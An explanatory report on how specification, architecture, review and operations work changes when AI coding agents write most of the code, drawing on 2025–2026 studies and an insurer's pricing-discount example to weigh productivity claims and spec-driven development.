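# The work of software engineers when AI agents write the code: specification, architecture, review and operations in regulated industries

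## What software engineers do, and what coding agents have taken over

Software engineering is the work of deciding what software must do, building it, checking it, and then running and changing it for as long as people depend on it. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, traces the discipline to the software crisis of the late 1960s, when programming changed from a mainly individual activity into an engineering process with distinct stages. Writing code, the instructions a computer carries out, is only one of those stages. Since 2025, coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code largely on their own, have taken over a large share of this stage. That leaves people to decide what the software must do, design its structure, check it and keep it running, unless agents take over those duties too. These duties are hardest in regulated industries such as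 insurance, where a firm must be able to show that its software follows the law.

### One change, from request to amendment

An insurer might want to give 10% off car insurance to customers who also insure their home with it. The change goes into the pricing engine, the software that calculates what each customer pays. It may take only twenty or thirty lines of code, but it goes through the whole software life cycle, from the first request to later amendments.

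The request comes from a product manager, or at an insurer often a pricing manager, who wants to keep more customers. An actuary (a specialist who estimates the cost of insured risks) works out whether the firm can afford a 10% discount. A business analyst then writes the specification, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check the software against. This takes longer than one might expect from the request, because the analyst has to find out whether the home policy must be active on the day of the quote or on the day the car policy starts, whether a landlord's policy counts, what happens if the customer cancels the home policy in March, and whether the 10% comes off before or after the other discounts. Each answer is a business rule, meaning a condition or calculation that the firm, a contract or the law imposes on the software's results.

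Next, an architect or senior developer settles the design. They decide whether the pricing engine looks up the home policy itself or receives the answer from another system, and what price a customer sees when that other system is down. A developer writes the code, along with automatic tests that feed in an invented customer and compare the premium with the expected one. In many firms, a separate tester then tries the whole quote from the customer's side. In code review, a second developer reads the change before the team accepts it. Most teams do this through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on, accept or refuse. Accepting it "merges" the change into the main code.

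Operations staff release the new version, sometimes to a small share of customers first, and watch for errors and slow responses. Pricing staff track how many customers receive the discount and how it affects the average premium. Half a year later, the insurer decides that pet insurance should also count towards the discount. A developer who may never have met the original author then has to find the code, work out why it was written that way, and change it without breaking the rest. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, recalls the computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that the durable asset of a software project is the shared understanding among the people who built it, and that this understanding decays when they leave.

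### Architect, product and operations

Three roles besides programming recur in this report. The architect is responsible for the software's structure, which means what parts it has, what each part does, and how the parts exchange data. Product is the role of deciding what to build, for whom, and what to leave out. Operations staff release the software, monitor it, and repair it when it fails.

Firms divide these roles among job titles very differently, so a title is a poor guide to who carries which duty. At a start-up with five staff, one engineer may hold all three roles. A large insurer may have a board of architects, a pricing department that makes the product decisions, and an operations team that belongs to an outside supplier. Other firms ask developers to operate whatever they build, an arrangement called DevOps. Surveys do little to separate the roles. *AI Coding Agents* (2026),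 from the research arm of the programming-tool maker JetBrains, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers, and roughly 90% fell into the single category of developer, programmer or software engineer. Architects, DevOps engineers, testers, and data and machine-learning specialists made up the remaining tenth.

### What "regulated" means for software

Nearly every firm falls under some law that touches its software, data protection being the obvious case. An industry is regulated in the stronger sense that matters here when the law, or a regulator acting under it, imposes duties of four kinds:

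- Duties on results, meaning what the software may and may not produce. British insurers may not quote a renewing home or motor customer more than they would quote an equivalent new customer.
- Duties on process, meaning how the firm builds and tests. Makers of medical devices commonly follow an international standard for the software life cycle, and its demands grow with the harm that a failure could do.
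- Duties to keep evidence. In aviation, developers trace requirements to the code and tests that cover them, and keep the records for the certifying authority.
- Named people who answer for the outcome. In British banking a senior manager, whose name the regulators hold, typically answers for the bank's technology.

Most regulated industries impose all four to some degree. For the home-and-car discount, the insurer must charge the correct premium and may also have to show, years later, who approved the change and why. Drawing on Sun and Staron's qualitative study of embedded and safety-critical software, Alenezi concludes that the need for predictable behaviour and traceable decisions rules out full autonomy for agents in such work. This judgement is about current practice in a few engineering fields and may not hold for an insurer's pricing engine.

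### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. It is built around a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and code to generate both. The harness is the set of instructions, tools, checks and limits around the model that determines what the agent can access and do. Schieferdecker describes a loop in which the agent plans an action, carries it out, observes and evaluates the outcome, and chooses the next step.

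A developer might give the agent the specification for the discount and ask it to make the change. The agent searches the pricing engine's files, finds an existing discount for claim-free driving, and plans to build the new one the same way. It edits three files and runs the tests. An older test fails because it checks for exactly four discounts on every quote, and there are now five. The agent reads the error message, corrects the test, runs everything again, and opens a pull request with a summary of what it did. All of this may take minutes. However, the agent can judge whether it has finished only from the specification, the existing code and the tests. If the insurer has a minimum premium that appears in none of these, the price can be wrong even though every test passes.

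Coding agents sometimes stop to ask permission before they modify a file, execute a command or access an outside resource. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied these requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying another 115. Some practitioners set limits in advance, some followed the agent as it worked, and some checked the result afterwards. How closely they supervised it depended on risk, trust and time pressure. They understood the agent mostly through what they could see, such as file changes and logs, and were much less sure what data it used and why it chose one action over another.

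Teams also steer agents with written instructions. An agent often starts a task without the knowledge of a project's habits that a new colleague picks up over months of review. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, counted the two most common kinds of instruction file on GitHub. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active projects had at least one, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. About half the sets contained a rule on verifying work before declaring it done. Across all sets, 74% of directives came without a reason, which leaves an agent little guidance in cases the rule doesn't cover.

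Many developers first used AI as autocomplete, which proposes the next line or few lines as they type. The developer accepts or rejects each proposal, runs the program and fixes what breaks. An agent can run the program and fix what breaks without a person. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an early large-scale study of agents on GitHub, identifies autonomy as the difference, since an agent can go from a description of a task to a complete pull request. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same shift inside the company, which makes the agent Claude Code. Until 2025 its staff copied short snippets out of a chatbot. Agents then began to edit whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

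"Vibe coding" is a way of using an agent rather than a type of tool. In its original sense, which Salerno and colleagues trace, the user describes what they want and accepts the code without reading or editing it. Researchers who have watched people vibe coding report that many do inspect the code, test it and change parts by hand, so the boundary is less clear in practice. In spec-driven development, by contrast, developers first write or refine a structured specification, and the agent works from that. An insurer could use the same agent on the same pricing engine in either way.

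### Capability in late 2026

Coding agents are often measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Anthropic says its best model could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later, and twelve-hour tasks a year after that. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's test tasks can measure.

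Results on a firm's own work are less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finished the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks come from an AI laboratory, so the same rates can't be assumed for insurance. They do show that success rates are rising quickly and vary too much between tasks for a single figure to describe what agents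 can do.

Agents have also moved beyond coding into review and operations. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran it over old changes, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. In an operations case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the agent access to the machines and little explanation. In about two hours, the agent found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would have taken a person two to three days. Anthropic sells these agents and picked its own examples. It also reports that agents still fall well short when they have to choose the goal rather than reach one that somebody else has set.

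### Adoption

Most professional developers now use agents. JetBrains Research found that 90% used them at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use at work in an April poll, at 40% of developers, 52% of architects and 37% of all respondents, up from 14% in 2025. The two surveys had different respondents and ran at slightly different times, which may explain part of the gap. JetBrains also sells coding agents, though it weighted its sample to correct for familiarity with its own products. Both surveys show that use has spread quickly, but neither gives a separate figure for insurers or banks.

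Traces in public code support this. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for agents' instruction files and signatures, and found them in at least 72% of projects that began after August 2025, against 26% of older ones. Many of the new projects are AI tools, and fewer use established languages such as Java and C#, so they resemble an insurer's software less than the older projects do. The share is lower when individual changes are counted. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) tracked, the share of commits (saved changes) with an agent's mark, excluding routine bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Such counts miss agents that leave no mark.

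Firms prefer to quote the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is more than 80% of merged code. The wider industry has no equivalent measurement, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The closest figure it cites is from a survey by the code-checking firm Sonar, whose respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

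Even an exact share would be hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that nobody knows how to convert the share into a gain in engineers' speed, and that it depends on what is counted, such as whether throwaway scripts are included. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that agents raised coding productivity, but that part of the gain never reached the finished software because changes queued up at code review.

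## Whether cheaper code moves the work elsewhere

A common argument about coding agents is that they shift engineers' work to other stages and remove less of it than one might expect. Schieferdecker puts it in terms of scarcity: as software becomes cheaper to generate, the skill to check it and the judgement to set its goals become relatively scarcer. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

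1. Coding is one stage among several in making software.
2. Agents make coding much faster and cheaper.
3. Agents do not speed up the other stages as much.
4. The other stages therefore limit how fast a firm can deliver software, and they take up most of people's time.

### The arithmetic

Let s be coding's share of the total working time, and k the factor by which agents speed coding up. If everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

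1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and first used it for computers that split a calculation among several processors. Suppose the home-and-car discount takes 100 hours of work from request to release, and 30 of those hours are coding. With an agent that codes ten times as fast, the coding takes 3 hours and the whole change takes 73, so the process is only 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the process would be only 1.43 times faster. The insurer would gain more by doubling the speed of the other stages and leaving coding unchanged, which would make the process 1.54 times faster.

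Coding also falls from 30% of the work on this change to about 4%, and the other stages rise from 70% to 96%, although they take no more time than before. If the insurer uses the 27 hours it saved to make more changes, the total hours spent on those other stages will rise, because each change also needs specification, review and release work.

All this assumes that agents don't change the speed of the other stages. If those stages become m times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k). The table shows the result when coding is ten times as fast.

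| Other stages | Coding was 30% of the work | Coding was 50% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Take 25% longer | 1.10 | 1.48 |
| Unchanged | 1.37 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2.01 | 2.61 |
| Twice as fast | 2.63 | 3.33 |
| Five times as fast | 5.88 | 6.67 |

A modest gain in the other stages therefore matters more than a further gain in coding. If coding takes 30% of the total time, going from an agent that codes ten times as fast to one that codes a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 1.37 to 1.42.

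### Coding's share of the work

Coding is one stage among several, but estimates of its share are rough. Dubach (2026), a technology commentator, puts it at 25–35% of the software life cycle. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who studied the implications of Anthropic's rise in code output, assumes 50% for AI researchers. That is about the median of the figures people told Kwa were reasonable, and Kwa stresses that it is uncertain.

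Coding's share of the work also differs between tasks. The discount needs little code but a lot of enquiry, so its share may be well under 30%. For a throwaway script with one user, the share can be close to 100%, so the whole job speeds up almost as much as the coding.

### How much faster coding has become

From February to June 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now a dated result because it reflects the tools of that period, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

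METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but it did not give a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did held back tasks that they were unwilling to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those with most to gain. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing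 heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, is consistent with this. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suggests that people take on tasks that AI makes easy but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. Even the lower figures may be too high, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

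The newest measurement is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November. Participants each spent eight hours of active work trying to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the speed-up is the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, on a single task with a clear score.

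The changes at ordinary firms are smaller. Chen and Stratton had data on about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers on average added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The corresponding increases for older autocomplete-style assistants were 12% and 5%, neither statistically significant. These averages include engineers who used the tools little, so the effect on regular users is probably larger. Still, a tenfold speed-up in coding looks like an overestimate for a typical firm in early 2026. It may be less of an overestimate for firms that use the models of late 2026 heavily.

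### Whether the other stages speed up too

The premise that agents are worse at other stages than at coding is the least secure of the three. At OpenAI, agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs, which is operations work, than at coding the software that serves models.

Better delegation could explain part of the rise in OpenAI's overall success rates because, as EconoTimes notes, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months, and that high-level planning made up only a small part of what agents did.

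That last limit may not hold for long. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" work if it completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the figure rests partly on Claude's own ratings. In one case Claude did almost all the work of diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy the fix.

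The best evidence against a bottleneck comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and thought AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An AI laboratory is also freer than an insurer to drop a slow step. If the law or the regulator requires somebody to approve a price change and record the reasons, the insurer has to find a faster way to do both or accept the delay.

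Agents can also slow other stages. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, which is the situation in the table's first row. Having agents review the code also costs money. Schieferdecker cites a study of one system in which several agents developed software together. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge.

### Code produced and software shipped

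If the other stages hold up the process, firms should produce much more code but only slightly more finished software. Chen and Stratton tested this by comparing firms that adopted agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. They measured finished software by counting resolved issues (single pieces of work that have gone into use) and resolved epics (whole features or projects) in Jira, a program teams use to track their work. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. The issues had not grown bigger either, judging by a model's estimates of how long each would take an engineer.

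This fits the argument but is a weaker test of it than it looks. If we treat 30% more code as coding that is 1.3 times as fast, and coding is 30% of the work, the formula gives only 7% more software, which is consistent with the data. We therefore can't tell from counts of finished software alone whether slower reviews limited the gain or coding was too small a part of the work to produce a large one.

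Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is harder to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. Kwa points out that if every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took up half of working time, code output could at most double, however fast the agents were. Either researchers can use extra code without a matching amount of other work, or much of the code is verbose or of little value.

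Kwa thinks that both are partly true. In Kwa's simplest model, Cobb-Douglas, extra code keeps adding to a researcher's output, but by less and less. If code output grows by a factor of M and coding's original share is β, total output grows by a factor of M^β. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, that factor is 2.83. If agents write 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, and speed up important code less than trivial code, the result falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settles on about 2.5, which covers only the effect of coding agents. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

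Fixed proportions seem the better model for a pricing engine. A researcher can use extra code to run another experiment, but an insurer has little use for code that implements a discount nobody has specified or approved.

Software can also be delayed while nobody is working on it. In June 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks and the software author Martin Fowler held a retreat in Switzerland for senior technologists, executives and consultants. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) describes a "two clocks" problem raised there. Teams were timing both how long they took to produce code and how long they waited for decisions. Developers had become far more productive, but the time from start to finish had not improved because work was now waiting for decisions and clear specifications.

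The discount might take 100 hours of work but 40 working days to reach customers, if the pricing committee meets only once a month. If coding takes four of those days, an agent that codes ten times as fast cuts the total to 36.4 days, a speed-up of 1.10. Waiting delays the discount but requires little work, so the stage that limits delivery may not be the one where people do most of their work.

The two clocks are weak evidence. They come from informal, participant-led sessions, not from a sample of teams with timings that others can check, and people who attend such a retreat are unlikely to be typical. Thoughtworks also sells help with these problems. In its report, the new bottleneck is verification in one place and decisions in another, and each may be true of different teams. A firm can test the claim with its own records, which usually include the dates when staff requested, approved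 and released each change.

### Where people's time goes

The most cited figure on developers' time is that 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. It comes from *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 people in both. All of them already used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. They rated whether they felt they spent more or less time on six activities when they used AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more).

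In April 2025, writing code averaged 1.93, where a score below the midpoint meant that participants felt they saved time. Testing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) also scored below the midpoint. Only reviewing code scored above it, at 3.15, so participants felt they spent barely more time on review. Among the 88 people whose answers could be compared, no single activity changed significantly over the six months, but the balance shifted significantly from creating software towards checking it.

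Vella and Blincoe suggest that much of the saved time goes into "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. This is an interpretation of the answers, since the questionnaire did not list it as an activity and nobody recorded hours. The second survey also ended before agents were in wide use. The study is good evidence that people felt they spent less time on coding, but much weaker evidence that the saved time went to the other stages.

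OpenAI's figures give some idea of what such supervision involves now. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day on average, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The figures don't show how long a researcher spends directing the agents or reading what they produce.

Some of the saved time also goes into work that nobody did before. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to a survey in August 2026 and analysed 331 answers to an open question about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. In 45% of the answers, developers described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new work around AI itself, such as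 directing agents and setting standards for them. The remaining 5.7% named no specific task. One developer reported spending time on "architecture and judgment instead of code".

These are shares of answers, not of working hours, and the question invited people to mention new things. Only 8.9% of those invited responded. AI models did much of the sorting of answers, although a researcher who separately sorted 50 answers mostly agreed with them. Choudhuri and colleagues caution that the pattern may differ in regulated industries. Still, the finding exposes the formula's assumption that the work is the same before and after. If code is cheap, an insurer may make the small pricing changes it has put off for years, and each will need a specification and somebody's approval.

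## Specifying what the software must do

A pricing manager in the product role may send the engineers a one-sentence request for the home-and-car discount. Before anyone can build the discount, somebody has to restate the request several times, each time settling something the original left open.

| Form | The pricing request in that form | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | People who insure their home with us should get a better deal on their car. | The aim, but no way to tell whether software meets it |
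| Requirement | The pricing engine must take 10% off the car premium of a customer who also has home insurance with us. | What the software must achieve |
| Business rule | A home policy counts only if it is active on the day the car policy starts. | A condition that the firm imposes on the result |
| Specification | If the customer has a home policy that is active on the car policy's start date, multiply the premium left after all other discounts by 0.9. Round to the nearest penny, and round half-pennies up. | What to calculate, precisely enough to check |
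| Conformance test | Premium after other discounts: £412.25. Home policy active on the start date: yes. Expected premium: £371.03. | The correct result in one case |

The business rule applies whatever software the firm uses. Even an insurer that calculated prices by hand would need to know which home policies count. The conformance test catches differences in rounding. Ten per cent off £412.25 leaves £371.025, and a program that rounds half-pennies to the nearest even penny, a common default, would charge £371.02 and fail the test.

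To turn the wish into a specification, somebody chose a percentage instead of a fixed sum, set it at 10%, and used the start date instead of the date of the quote. These are product decisions. If the pricing manager doesn't make them, the programmer or the coding agent will, often without telling anyone.

### Spec-driven development

In spec-driven development, people make these decisions in a written specification before a coding agent writes the code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) defines a "spec" as a structured document in natural language that describes the software's behaviour and guides the agent. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are tools for this approach, and the American car insurer GEICO promotes it in *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* on its engineering blog.

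The fullest evidence on how people use spec-driven development comes from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for it, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 active projects. They also found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, though one automated account had generated nearly a fifth of those.

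For the home-and-car discount, the process might go like this:

1. The engineer describes the change and its purpose, and the agent drafts the specification. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) advises engineers to leave out technical details at this stage.
2. The agent looks for gaps in the draft and asks about them. The engineer answers, or takes the question to the pricing manager, and the agent updates the document. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* lists this as a command of its own, "clarify".
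3. The engineer sets technical limits, for example that the pricing engine must not query the home-insurance system directly. The agent writes a plan within those limits.
4. The agent splits the plan into tasks that it can build and test separately. In Kiro each task carries the numbers of the requirements it serves, so the engineer can look for requirements that no task covers.
5. The agent carries out the tasks. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends small steps with a human check after each, before an error can spread to later ones.
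6. The engineer checks the finished change against the specification, using tests and sometimes reading the code.

Agarwal and colleagues found that most people who used the tools but did not make them read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. People who read the whole specification typically worked in organisations where people in several roles reviewed it together. Nearly everyone verified the code mainly through tests that agents had written. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three.

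Many practitioners also skip the process for small tasks. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* offers a shorter path for smaller features that omits the clarify step. Size is a poor criterion for an insurer, because the discount needs little code but changes what thousands of customers pay. A few interviewees decided based on risk or the consequences of failure instead, which suits regulated work better.

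The benefits of working from a specification are uncertain. Most interviewees thought it made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as direct prompting, and they could not prove that the code was better. In September 2025, when Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria, though the tools have changed since then.

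Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the gain from writing a specification may come less from the document than from having to think the goal through before handing it to the agent. Writing one may also make the code easier to check. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) said code that "started from your own specification is a lot less effort to review".

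### The document after the code changes

Teams differ in what they do with the specification when the software has to change, for example when the insurer extends the discount to pet insurance. Some practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues keep a living specification, which they edit whenever the software's behaviour changes. Others write a new document for each change and keep the old ones as a record. A few throw the document away once the code works. Böckeler describes a more radical arrangement, in which people edit only the specification and an agent regenerates the code from it. When Böckeler tried this with an early tool, the same specification produced different code on different runs.

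A living specification would give the developer the current discount rule in one place. With a record of changes, the developer has to read both documents to work out which parts of the older one still apply, and an agent searching the files may use the outdated rule.

Code and specification can come to differ in two ways. If the specification sets a discount of 10% and the agent builds 12%, Agarwal and colleagues call it implementation drift. If the firm later raises the discount to 12% and nobody edits the specification, they call it spec decay. An automatic check can detect the mismatch, but someone who knows what the firm intended has to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

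Technical detail makes a specification more likely to go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues had an AI model judge 1,000 documents from the active projects, and estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain details of how to build the software. Three quarters of those name particular classes, functions, files or library versions. A developer who tidies up the code may change all of these without changing any customer's price, which leaves the specification out of date. In the same projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded version. This figure overstates the neglect, because some files are records of past changes, which nobody is supposed to edit, and moving a file hides its earlier history.

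### Why specifications are incomplete

Even a well-kept specification leaves out cases that nobody has thought of, such as a couple whose home policy is in one name and whose car policy is in the other. Many such cases come to light only when somebody starts the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent database tasks with facts missing. The agent identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The researchers chose gaps that would surface during the work, which partly explains the difference, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a careful reading of the document alone.

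Words can also have several meanings. It may be unclear whether "home policy" includes a landlord's policy, or whether a policy that ends on the day the car policy starts is "active" that day. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ambiguities in programming tasks into ten types, including undefined terms, boundary cases, the order of operations and rounding. One of its examples is an instruction to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

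Rules that are clear on their own can be ambiguous when combined. Suppose the insurer also takes £20 off for buying online. On a £400 premium, subtracting £20 and then taking off 10% gives £342, while the reverse order gives £340. With ten optional discounts, there are 45 pairs whose order might matter and 1,024 possible combinations. The same ambiguity arises with a price floor, the lowest premium the engine will charge, and it cost the insurers in the next section much more.

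The hardest gaps to find come from tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but have never written down. Everyone in the pricing department may know that the caravan cover sold under the home-insurance brand doesn't count as home insurance, and leave this out of the specification because it doesn't occur to them that anyone could think otherwise. Some of the Microsoft developers whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed now write such knowledge down for their agents as specifications and standards, but they can record only what they realise they know. Other rules survive only in old code, which a later section covers.

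In an existing system, a gap in the specification usually affects one piece of behaviour, according to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), but in a new one it can affect the architecture and the interfaces on which everything else depends.

### Whether agents ask or guess

A human programmer who finds a gap in the specification may stop and ask the person responsible, such as a pricing manager. Coding agents can ask too, and some have a dedicated tool for it. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't ask has to resolve the ambiguity itself and build one version. The user may never learn that there was a choice.

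Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents would ask for clarification without being told when to ask. They took coding tasks from real projects and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. Across all their tasks, 42% of the gaps were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed a gap. Given all the facts at the start, the four models solved 67–85% of the coding tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 1–9%, and their questions uncovered only 24–36% of the gaps.

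The benchmark included only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing, so the fall doesn't measure how often guesses go wrong in ordinary work. It does show that these models, from early 2026, mostly failed to ask when they needed to. The models in *Ambig-SWE* (2025) also struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, though their results improved by up to 74% when they interacted with the user. Fang and colleagues found that models that were better at coding were not necessarily better at asking. Extra reasoning improved the code but did little to help the models spot ambiguities.

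Newer models do much better when the process requires them to ask questions before they build. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent had to question a simulated client before building and could ask nothing afterwards. The researchers tested two of the nine models under three conditions, and counted a task as solved only if the software passed every test.

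| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss caused by the missing information. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks after asking.

The scores without questions are very low partly because of how the tests work. Some of the missing facts were how to start the program and what form its input should take, and software that gets these wrong can fail even if the rest is correct. Every test must also pass, which is a strict standard. An agent that met each requirement 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 59% of tasks with five requirements, which is about the average here.

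The simulated client answered from a complete list of requirements, which a pricing manager doesn't have, so an agent's questions may help less in a real firm, particularly with tacit knowledge. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, since a question helps only if the answer matters and the user can give it. Agents can also misunderstand an answer. In *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues questioned the agent about requirements that the client had fully explained, and it still got 3–6% of them wrong, depending on the model.

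Better methods can reduce the guessing. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a procedure for finding questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With the same limit of five questions, it beat leaving the decision to the model for all four agents tested. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it then solved more tasks. For now, an insurer would do better to make questions a compulsory step than to let the agent decide when to ask.

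### Whether a complete specification is the program

Many programmers doubt that specifications can save much work. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a specification can reliably produce a working program only if it settles every choice that affects whether the program works. Such a specification has to be as precise as code, and writing it takes much the same work as programming, in a language less suited to it.

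Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating agents. OpenAI says an agent can build Symphony from its specification, which lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries, and in places is code. But when Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell from the specification, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on the simple task of creating an empty repository. Gonzalez also points to YAML, a widely used data format with a very detailed specification and a set of conformance tests. Most programs that read YAML still don't follow the specification fully.

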